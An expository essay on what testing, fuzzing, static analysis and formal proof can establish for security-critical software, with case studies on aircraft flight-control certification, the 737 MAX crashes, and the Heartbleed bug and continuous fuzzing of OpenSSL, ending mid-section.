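# Proof, testing and "good enough" assurance for security-critical software

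## What testing, static analysis and proof each establish

Software assurance means gathering evidence that a program does what it should and nothing that it should not. This evidence matters most for security-critical software, such as encryption libraries, operating-system kernels and the access controls of a cloud service, because this code stops attackers from reading, altering or blocking what they have no right to. Engineers can test a program by running it, or use static analysis to examine its code without running it. They can also prove mathematically that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Only proof covers every input, but it costs so much that organisations release nearly all software without it. They rely on partial assurance, which is evidence of soundness that does not cover every behaviour. The question is when partial assurance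 is acceptable for software that attackers will target.

### Testing and fuzzing

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A failed test shows that a bug exists, but a passed test shows only that the program gave the expected result for that input. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be correct. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...", and that establishing correctness requires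 examining the mechanism's internal structure.

If a program has few enough inputs, a tester can run it on all of them. John Regehr counts this as a proof by exhaustion in *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, but it is rarely feasible.

Fuzzing runs a program on a large number of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes or wrong results. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, writes that he moved to fuzzing after twelve years spent mainly on proof and related methods, because fuzzing worked on projects with millions of lines of code and found bugs that developers fixed. An early fuzzer built by his student Christopher Lidbury found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a language for programming graphics processors.

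A fuzzer can detect crashes more easily than wrong answers, because it has no independent record of the right answers. Testers call this the oracle problem. Donaldson's GraphicsFuzz avoids it by rewriting a graphics program in ways that should leave its picture unchanged, then comparing the two pictures. A large difference suggests a bug in the compiler. Some of the bugs were serious. On a Samsung phone, for example, a malicious web page could capture the contents of other browser tabs.

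Fuzzing cannot rule out errors on inputs that the generator did not produce, or errors that the oracle could not recognise. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the program already was as on how sophisticated the fuzzer is. A run that finds no bugs may therefore reflect good code or a weak search.

### Static analysis and model checking

Static analysis examines code without running it, so nobody has to pick inputs, but computability theory limits what it can do. The University of Basel lecture *Rice's Theorem* uses the theorem to show that no tool can decide for every program whether a buffer (a fixed stretch of memory) can overflow. Such a tool could also decide whether any program halts, since one could add a deliberate overflow after the program's last step and ask the tool whether it happens. Alan Turing proved that no procedure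 can decide this for all programs.

Every automatic tool therefore gives something up. A sound analysis misses no error of the kind it checks for, but it may raise false alarms. It analyses a simplified program that can do everything the real one can, plus some things the real one cannot, so if the simplified program is free of the error, the real one is too. Donaldson's GPUVerify looked for data races this way. A data race occurs when two threads (strands of a program that run at the same time) access the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. The tool checked an arbitrary pair of threads and assumed that the others could have left any values in shared memory. This assumption made it feasible to check programs with thousands of threads, but it caused false alarms wherever safety depended on what the other threads had actually written, and users could not tell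 these alarms from real bugs at first glance.

An unsound analysis may miss errors. Its designers usually accept this in return for fewer false alarms or more speed. For instance, the analysis may search for code patterns that often indicate errors. Its reports can be very useful, but an empty report is weak evidence that the code has no errors.

Model checking explores every state that a model of a system can reach, and if the system can break a stated property, the model checker returns the steps that lead there. But there can be too many states to search. Ten components with ten states each have up to 10 billion combinations, and twenty have up to 10^20. Engineers therefore often search exhaustively only up to a certain size, on the hypothesis that most design errors show up in some small example. Donaldson's group did this for the rules of two programming languages for graphics processors.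 After fixing the problems they found, they searched well past the size at which the last one had appeared and found no more, though a larger counterexample could still exist.

### Proof

Formal verification, or proof, uses machine-checked mathematics to show that a program meets its specification for every input and state the model covers. A fragment from Dijkstra shows how a short argument can cover unlimited inputs. Two variables initially satisfy 0 ≤ r < dd. The program halves dd and then, if dd ≤ r, subtracts dd from r. The relation still holds afterwards. Halving dd leaves r less than twice the new dd, so either r is already less than dd or subtracting dd once brings it into range.

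After the halving, 0 ≤ r < 2dd. If dd ≤ r, the program subtracts dd from r, which gives 0 ≤ r < dd. If r < dd, the program leaves r unchanged, and 0 ≤ r < dd already holds. These two cases cover every pair of values, so no pair needs to be tested.

Proofs about real programs are far longer, and a machine checks them. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a person or an AI model supplies the argument, and the checker rejects any step that does not follow. With verifiers such as Dafny, the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver attempts the rest of the proof. Both approaches take a lot of work. By Donaldson's account, the verified compiler CompCert has around 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of correctness proof. When a proof attempt fails, the program may be wrong, or the proof may only need another intermediate step. With automatic solvers, even renaming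 a variable can cause a proof that used to succeed to time out.

### Accident and attack

How much a gap in the evidence matters depends on who supplies the inputs. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes programs that must survive random faults, which he calls Murphy's computer, from programs that must survive an intelligent adversary. He calls writing the latter "programming Satan's computer", a phrase he borrows from Anderson and Roger Needham.

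If testers draw inputs the way users will, a long run without failures puts an upper limit on how often users will encounter one by accident, though the limit is loose unless the run is very long. The limit doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. The chance of failure then depends on the attacker's knowledge, skills, resources and motivation, as CSIAC's *Securing Systems through Software Reliability Engineering* notes, and test runs don't measure those.

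One line of code can show how testing, static analysis and proof differ. A program receives a message, reads the length i that the sender declares, and reserves i + 1 bytes of memory. The programmer assumes that i + 1 is greater than i, but Abrams and Zelkowitz (1995) warn in *Striving for correctness* that this can be false on real computers, because fixed-size numbers overflow. If the program stores lengths as 32-bit numbers, from 0 to 4,294,967,295, the line works for every length except the largest, where adding 1 gives 0. The program then reserves no space and writes the message over whatever lies next in memory. This violates memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not.

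A million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of hitting that value. If messages arrived with random lengths, the program would fail about once in 4.3 billion messages, and its operators might never find out. An attacker who knows the value can make it fail every time. Someone reading the code may find the flaw at once, because overflow is a familiar problem, and a tester who deliberately tries extreme values needs only one test. Anyone trying to prove that the program reserves more than i bytes for every 32-bit i will get stuck at the addition, because the statement is false. Testing every value would also find the flaw, and would take 72 minutes at a million tests a second. If the function took two such numbers, testing every pair at that rate would take more than 580,000 years.

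Large programs contain many flaws, which gives attackers a statistical advantage over defenders. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from his premises. The corrected figures strengthen his argument.) The model is crude because it assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that everyone searches at random. Attackers and defenders with similar tools would find more bugs in common than the model predicts. Anderson also suggests ways to overcome the attacker's advantage, including a single fix that removes a whole class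 of bugs, and a security-critical part small enough for engineers to find all of its bugs.

### What every proof assumes

Proof removes the attacker's advantage in choosing inputs, but only within limits. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes a proof as guaranteeing that specific properties hold within a specific model if specific assumptions hold. Three assumptions are common to all proofs.

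The specification has to be right, because a proof checker can reject a bad argument but cannot detect that somebody proved the wrong statement. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which concerns security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, lists a correct proof of a wrong specification among the remaining risks and offers human review as the defence. Often the fault is an omission. Böhme's example is the Markup tool that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018, which let users crop pictures. In 2023 researchers found that the cropped-out part was still in the file. A proof that the tool displayed the right picture would have succeeded, because nobody had thought to require that the cropped-out part be deleted. A specification also limits which uses the proof covers. In OSS-Verify, a system that *Pre-QED* (2026) describes, the specification comes from an existing fuzz harness,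 the small program that feeds inputs to a library under test. The proof covers exactly the calls that the harness makes, and other programs may call the library differently.

A proof applies to a real machine only if its model fits that machine. Dijkstra's argument depends on exact halving. On a computer that rounds half of 3 down to 1, the starting values dd = 3 and r = 2 both end as 1, so r is no longer smaller than dd. Similarly, the faulty line that reserves i + 1 bytes would pass a proof that treats lengths as unbounded integers. Models also leave out things an attacker can observe, such as how long a computation takes. The Spectre attack on processors used such an omission to bypass the seL4 kernel's proved confidentiality.

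The trusted base has to be sound. This is everything the proof assumes is correct, such as the hardware, the compiler, the proof checker and any unverified code. For example, the proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge* are about source code, but the computer runs the output of an unverified compiler. Checking tools also have bugs. Researchers found fifty in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, by feeding it random C programs. Donaldson, who reports this and has tested such tools himself, is not fully convinced that these bugs are as dangerous as they sound.

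### What testing still covers

Verified code therefore still needs tests. Regehr imagines a robot whose software provably obeys Isaac Asimov's law against harming people. Even though the proof is valid, the robot could hurt someone if its makers used a buggy compiler, a buggy processor or a camera that cannot reliably recognise a human. An end-to-end test exercises all of these components together and relies on far fewer assumptions about them, though it may miss the fault.

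Regehr would let proof replace testing only if people have grounds to trust the verification tool, the specification and every unverified layer, and if the specification captures every property of interest. Specifications are complicated and need debugging much as code does. Some properties, such as ease of use, can be tested but perhaps not formally specified. In the long run, Regehr expects proof mainly to save effort, since rechecking a program after a small change could take little work once the first proof exists.

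Every method leaves some residual risk, the chance that a serious flaw remains after all checks have passed, and somebody has to accept it. Abrams and Zelkowitz informally describe assurance as a "warm fuzzy feeling" that a system will reduce residual risk to a level set in advance. They admit that managers must choose among methods without good evidence about which work best. Incentives complicate the choice. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Anderson's textbook, observes that systems often fail because one party pays for the protection while another carries the risk, and a firm that pays but does not carry the risk can be willing to accept a great deal of it. Judging a decision to release software without full proof therefore requires knowing what its makers checked, what they left unchecked, what the checking cost, and who accepted the remaining risk and why.

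## Aircraft flight-control software

Before a regulator lets a new airliner carry passengers, the maker must document how it specified, reviewed and tested the software. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and the sensors and move the control surfaces, so a software fault could cause a crash. Makers have proved only some parts of this software, or narrow properties of it, yet its record is very good. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reported that Airbus flight-control systems built with diversity, meaning differently designed versions that back each other up, had seen massive use across the Airbus fleets with apparently no critical failure.

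### The levels of DO-178C

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the industry body RTCA, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. Safety engineers first work out how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft. The worst effect determines the level assigned to the software that performs that function. That level sets how many objectives the developers must meet and how much of the code's structure their tests must exercise.

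| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic (usually loss of the aircraft) | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both true and false |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Primary flight-control software is level A. Its developers derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

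MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. A decision is an expression that the program evaluates as true or false, and its conditions are the separate yes-or-no facts in it. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program raises the ground spoilers, the panels on the wings that help an aircraft stay down and slow after landing, if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. Four tests are enough:

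| Armed | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of the left wheels in rows one and three, and of the right wheels in rows three and four. Three conditions have eight combinations, so the saving here is small, but a decision with 20 conditions has 1,048,576 combinations and may need only 21 tests.

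Those four tests can still miss a serious bug. If the programmer had mistakenly required exactly one set of wheels to be down, all four would pass, but the spoilers would stay flat after a normal landing with both sets on the ground. Any test based on the requirement for a normal landing would expose the mistake, so developers must derive tests from requirements and use coverage to look for gaps rather than treat it as a target.

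Meeting all 71 DO-178C objectives does not establish how likely the software is to fail. The standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data such as defect counts. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

### Proof in place of some tests

DO-333, a supplement that RTCA published alongside DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with proof, for example by proving that a function meets its detailed requirements. The method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption behind the proof. They cannot measure coverage on code they never ran, so they must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. They must still run some tests on the real hardware, to cover the compiler and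 the processor. Airbus had already replaced unit tests with proofs for some A380 software under DO-178C's predecessor.

Airbus has also used Astrée, a sound static analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris. Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow, invalid pointers and access beyond the end of an array. In 2003 it analysed the A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes on a PC. It raised no alarms, so engineers had no false alarms to investigate. Because the analysis is sound, the absence of alarms ruled out these errors, provided the engineers had given the tool correct sensor ranges and hardware assumptions.

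A sound tool rarely analyses a program of that size without raising false alarms. Flight-control code suits such a tool because it allocates no memory while running and most of it is generated from diagrams in a regular style. Digital filters, which smooth a signal by mixing each new reading with earlier outputs, were harder to analyse. If an analyser tracks only the smallest and largest value of each variable, its bounds for some filters widen at every step until it warns of an overflow that cannot happen. Cousot's group extended Astrée to enclose pairs of successive outputs in an ellipse, which gives a bound that holds at every step.

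A program could be proved free of run-time errors and still push the aircraft's nose down at the wrong moment. But even limited uses of proof can have practical benefits. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verified compiler CompCert let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

### One failure in a billion hours

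Aviation guidance calls for catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Rushby explain how to turn this requirement into a failure rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, the total exposure across all 100 conditions is about a billion hours. Each condition must therefore occur less than about once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

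Testing cannot show that a program meets this target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a program that receives realistic inputs and fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Its probability of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Suppose the testers want 99% confidence that the rate is below λ. They then need a failure-free run so long that a program with rate λ would survive it only 1% of the time. If α stands for that 1%, they need e^(−λt) = α, which gives

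t = ln(1/α) / λ

With α = 0.01, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour the run must last about 4.6 billion hours, or some 525,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines would still need 525 years. Lowering the confidence from 99% to 90% only halves the time, so the run is long almost entirely because the rate is so low.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a target ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a single failure on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could extrapolate from how quickly the failure probability falls as bugs are removed. In an earlier experiment, removing bugs had reduced one program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. At ten inputs a second, their target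 requires a probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by considering an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for t hours without failure. On their analysis, the observer should put the probability that it runs for another s hours without failure at t / (t + s). After a thousand failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of surviving a billion more.

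Greater confidence than this requires other evidence, such as the track record of the developer's methods. Littlewood and Strigini found that a short record adds little. If a method has succeeded on all n past projects, the same approach gives a chance of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that it will succeed again, which is 92% after ten successes. The calculation assumes that all the projects were alike, and they thought even this figure optimistic.

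Regulators dealt with the problem by excluding software faults from the 10⁻⁹ requirement for airliners. Developers instead meet the objectives for the software's level. Littlewood and Strigini objected that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements where engineers treat every other risk numerically. Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Rushby gave a partial defence of the practice. A program with no faults never fails, so evidence that it is probably faultless can support a reliability claim that no feasible test could. They argued that DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, is best understood as a way of gathering such evidence, and that experience supports this view. But that experience came after the aircraft had entered service, so it gives good grounds for trusting the next program only if that program resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini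 pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

### Backup channels

Engineers often reach high reliability by combining less reliable parts. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

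Butler and Finelli objected to the assumption of independence. They cited an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because separate teams tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs. Testing would not reliably reveal these joint failures in a very reliable system. If two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would put the joint rate near 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about a thousand times too low.

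Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is justified. They started from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might plausibly have claimed it was perfect, meaning that it would never fail critically however long it operated.

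Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails when the plant needs it, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect depends on its design and not on the input. Once p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the complex channel on a hard input therefore doesn't change the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The probability that the system fails is then at most p_A × p_B.

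Assessors do not know these two values exactly, and one mistake in the safety requirements could defeat both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, C, for common causes. They suggest a p_A of 10⁻³, which tests can support, a cautious p_B of 10⁻², and a C of 10⁻⁵. The total, p_A × p_B + C, is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Better code that improved both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay near 10⁻⁵ unless better requirements also reduced C.

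Littlewood and Rushby propose a design in which a simple, formally verified monitor checks a complex system and raises an alarm if that system violates a safety property. Since an aircraft cannot shut down in flight, the alarm lets another system take over. The monitor needs only a short specification, which makes it a good candidate for proof. But it also adds a new risk, because a false alarm can switch off a working system.

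### Hoare's explanation

Tony Hoare, who had helped to found the theory of program proof, tried to explain why unproved software was working so well in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He cited an analysis of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, mostly from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

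Much of Hoare's answer concerned ordinary engineering discipline. Designers had to defend their decisions before experienced colleagues, and at best, managers responded to a failed test by correcting both the bug and the method that had produced it. Sutter (2009), in *Hoare on Testing*, quotes his later admission that he had got testing "spectacularly wrong" because he had not realised that tests succeed because "they test the programmer, not the program". Programmers also over-engineered their systems, checking data that should already have been correct and making it possible to restart quickly after a fault. Hoare credited theory as well, since research on proof had shaped the programming languages and coding habits that prevent many errors.

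Hoare compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. Debugging removes the first kind. Users can tolerate many of the second kind that remain, because they use even general-purpose programs in highly stereotyped ways. Suppose users of a large system report 100 new errors a year, each from circumstances that should recur only once in 5,000 years. Hoare's crude extrapolation was that the system would contain about half a million such errors. Correcting 100 a year would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20%, so he thought it better for both supplier and customer to leave them alone.

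This explains how software can be full of errors and still work well, but the explanation depends on people continuing to use the software in the same way. Hoare also noted that some of the methods do not suit every setting. Automatic checks that reset suspicious records had extended the time between crashes of one system from hours to months. Losing an occasional record this way is acceptable in a telephone exchange but not in air traffic control.

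### The 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, came from a function that worked as its designers had specified. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the function, called MCAS, to bring the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when a sensor showed the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

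In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. During development, Boeing also increased how far one activation could move the stabiliser, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false high readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilot reactions had not included a false sensor reading or the many alerts it would set off in the cockpit.

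The error in MCAS lay in the hazard assessment, which comes before DO-178C and on which the choice of software level depends. A catastrophic rating would have triggered the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, which would have ruled out relying on one sensor. More code coverage would not have helped, and Astrée could have found no run-time errors in MCAS. A proof that the code met its requirements would also have succeeded, because the requirements allowed the dangerous behaviour. Proof could have exposed the flaw only if someone had first written down a property such as "no single false reading can push the nose down further than the pilots can correct".

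Earlier incidents had followed the same pattern. In 2008 an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because a poor algorithm failed to filter out false spikes in the same kind of sensor data. In 2005 an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines despite having plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Littlewood and Rushby recount that two computers managed the fuel, and the one rated healthier had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit detected the low fuel, but the warning computer was designed to discard that unit's signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that critical software usually meets its detailed requirements and that the faults often lie in the requirements. They therefore advise designing monitors to check the safety of the whole aircraft.

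The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing also learned too slowly from the first MAX crash. The FAA estimated afterwards that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Boeing's redesign compares readings from both sensors and limits MCAS to one activation each time they show a steep angle.

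### What an attacker would change

Aviation's safety record depends on several conditions. The code changes slowly, so years of flying are evidence about the program still in use. Engineers know the environment well enough to write realistic tests, and redundant systems prevent many single faults from causing accidents. Airlines and investigators report incidents, so a fault found on one aircraft leads to a correction on the others. The MAX crashes show what can happen, even without an attacker, when redundancy is missing and the response to an incident is slow.

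The zero-failure formula limits the failure rate only if the software runs in a known environment, which it no longer does when someone is attacking it. Hoare's half a million rare errors are harmless only as long as nobody deliberately looks for them, as an attacker would.

Redundancy also protects less against attack than against accidental failure. Identical copies share every bug, so one malicious input can defeat them all. Differently designed versions are a better defence, though an attacker can look for inputs that defeat several of them or falsify the sensor data they share. In the two-channel bound, p_A is effectively 1 if an attacker can find an input on which the complex channel fails. With Littlewood and Rushby's figures, p_A × p_B then rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100. All the remaining protection comes from the simple channel, and only if the claim that it is perfect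 covers inputs that an attacker might send.

Incident reporting still helps, but accidental faults tend to appear on one aircraft at a time, whereas an attacker who knows of a flaw can use it against many before engineers fix it. Changing code slowly is then a drawback as well as a strength, because the flaw stays in service until the fixed software has been verified again. A separate aviation security standard, DO-326A, covers deliberate interference, and aircraft makers try to protect flight-control computers from attackers by isolating them from other networks. Software that must accept messages from anyone on the internet cannot rely on that isolation.

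## OpenSSL, Heartbleed and continuous fuzzing

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts connections for a large share of the world's websites, so it has to process messages from anyone who connects. In April 2014 its developers announced that a bug called Heartbleed had let strangers read the memory of servers running OpenSSL. The faulty code had passed two standard checks, review by a second programmer and the library's usual tests. Many organisations had also run bug-finding tools on OpenSSL. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) examines why these checks failed and which others would have worked.

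### The missing length check

The bug was in the code for heartbeats, short messages that one computer sends to check that the other end of an encrypted connection is still there. A heartbeat request contains some data, called the payload, and a two-byte number that states the payload's length. The receiver has to send the same payload back. OpenSSL did this in four steps:

1. It read the stated length from the request.
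2. It reserved enough memory for a reply with a payload of that length.
3. It copied that many bytes into the reply, starting where the payload began.
4. It sent the reply.

Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL never compared the payload length stated in a heartbeat request with the number of bytes that had arrived. An attacker could therefore send a payload of one byte and state a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. OpenSSL would reply with that byte and whatever followed it in memory, which might include passwords, other users' messages or the server's private key. With the key, the attacker could impersonate the site. The attack needed no password, usually left nothing in the server's logs, and could be repeated any number of times.

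The fix was a few lines of code that discard any request whose stated length is too large for the message, as the heartbeat standard already required. But the faulty version had been available for just over two years, since March 2012, and affected Google, Wikipedia, the US Postal Service and many others. One breach that began with Heartbleed exposed data on an estimated 4.5 million patients of Community Health Systems, an American hospital company. Wheeler cites strong evidence that nobody was scanning widely for vulnerable servers before the announcement, though targeted attacks could have gone unnoticed.

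### Why the usual checks missed it

Most developers test whether a program handles valid input correctly, because users complain when it doesn't. Such tests would have missed Heartbleed, since OpenSSL responded correctly to heartbeat requests that stated their true length. Measuring code coverage would not have helped either, even with MC/DC, the measure that the most critical aircraft software must satisfy. Coverage tools identify code that no test has run, so they could not show that a length check was missing. A test based on the standard's rule about false lengths would have exposed the bug.

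Static analysers did look for this kind of error. Regehr and his students went through some of the 151 defects that the analyser Coverity reported in OpenSSL, but Heartbleed was not on the list. A tool can find such a bug by taint analysis, which follows data from an untrusted source to an operation where it could do harm. Lippert (2014), in *Heartbleed and static analysis*, calls the two ends the source and the sink, which in Heartbleed were the network and the copying step. The several layers of indirect calls between them were too complicated for most tools to follow. GrammaTech's analyser could have tracked data from the network, but its makers had left this feature off because it was too slow. When they turned it on for the right piece of code, it found the bug, but Wheeler does not count this as a success because they already knew where to look. The only tool he identified that could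 find Heartbleed without special configuration was CQual++, a little-used free analyser that one of its users called difficult to run and interpret. Coverity added a suitable check within days of the announcement.

Fuzzers missed Heartbleed because of the oracle problem, the difficulty of telling whether a program has behaved correctly. They mostly detected bugs through crashes. Writing past the end of a buffer often crashes a program, but reading past the end usually doesn't. A fuzzer could have sent a request that triggered Heartbleed, received 64 kilobytes of memory containing secrets, and recorded the test as passed.

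Neel Mehta's team at Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014 by reading the code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it on 2 April with a fuzzer that also examined the replies. The fuzzer raised a warning because the reply was much larger than the request, then an alarm because of what the reply contained.

### What would have caught it

Wheeler lists about a dozen methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. These are the main ones:

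| Method | How it would have caught Heartbleed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with invalid input | A request with a false length should get no reply | Developers have to think of what should not happen |
| Fuzzing with a memory checker | The checker stops the program when it reads out of bounds | The fuzzer has to send heartbeats and vary their lengths |
| Review with a checklist | Reviewers must show that the code validates every untrusted field | It covers new changes, not old code |
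| Fuzzing that examines replies | The reply is far too large | Somebody has to describe what normal replies look like |
| A safer programming language | The language blocks reads outside a buffer | Rewriting a large library takes great effort |
| Sound static analysis | The tool cannot show that the read stays in bounds, so it raises an alarm | Such tools restrict how programs use memory |
| Proof | The proof gets stuck at the copying step | It takes scarce expertise and suits small programs best |

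Astrée, which found no run-time errors in the A340's flight-control code, could not have analysed OpenSSL, because it cannot handle programs that allocate memory while running. A proof would have needed only a very modest specification to expose the missing length check. C gives no meaning to a read outside a buffer, so an attempt to prove almost anything about the heartbeat code would have failed until somebody added the check. Researchers later wrote a proof for OpenSSL's SHA-256 code, which computes digital fingerprints, but it did not cover the heartbeat code.

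Wheeler already knew about the bug when he compiled his list. Developers in 2012 had to choose among these methods without knowing which bug they were looking for, and OpenSSL had only one person working on it full time. Still, the cheapest methods on the list required no new research. In the one comparison he cites between careful human review and tools, reviewers found 15 serious vulnerabilities in a sample program. Two commercial analysers found six and one, all of which the reviewers had also found. But review is slow, and someone has to repeat it as the code changes, which is much easier to do with fuzzing.

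### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Memory checkers already existed. AddressSanitizer, released in 2012, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program as soon as it touches one. It slows programs by 73% on average, which is usually acceptable in testing. Fuzzers also had to get better at reaching the right code. Early ones generated or changed inputs blindly, while a coverage-guided fuzzer observes which parts of the program each input reaches and builds on the inputs that reach something new. Two popular ones, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, work roughly like this:

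1. Engineers compile the program with extra instructions that record which branches each run takes, and usually with a memory checker.
2. They supply a few sample inputs, which form the starting corpus.
3. The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus and changes it at random.
4. It runs the program on the changed input.
5. If the program crashes or the checker stops it, the fuzzer saves the input so that engineers can reproduce the bug.
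6. If the run took a new branch, or took a known branch a different number of times, the fuzzer may add the input to the corpus.
7. It goes back to step 3.

Suppose a program rejects every file that does not begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. A blind fuzzer has one chance in 4.3 billion per try of guessing all four. A coverage-guided fuzzer can detect each correct byte because the program then reaches a new branch. If it changes one of the four bytes at random on each try and always builds on its best input so far, it needs about 1,024 tries per byte, or about 4,100 in all. This advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes at once, and fuzzers then need other techniques.

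In 2015 the journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck ran AFL with AddressSanitizer on an old version of OpenSSL and found Heartbleed in six hours on ordinary hardware. Wheeler notes that this would have been harder in early 2014, when AFL was barely known and did not work well with AddressSanitizer.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to run such fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects, including OpenSSL. Maintainers supply the harness for their own code. The service fuzzes new versions as the code changes and reports bugs to the maintainers privately. In May 2025 Google said the service had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

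Software outside such a programme can be in much worse condition. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) describes a campaign that ran two fuzzers for three days each on programs from Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, and found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs. The researchers did not repeat the campaign on OSS-Fuzz projects because they thought a few more days of fuzzing were very unlikely to find anything new there.

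### What fuzzing can do that proof could not

Donaldson left verification for fuzzing partly because his proof tools were unpredictable. GPUVerify relied on automatic solvers that worked very well on some programs and very badly on others, often for no apparent reason, and switching solvers could change the results dramatically. A colleague had already advised him, "if you want to have impact, change field".

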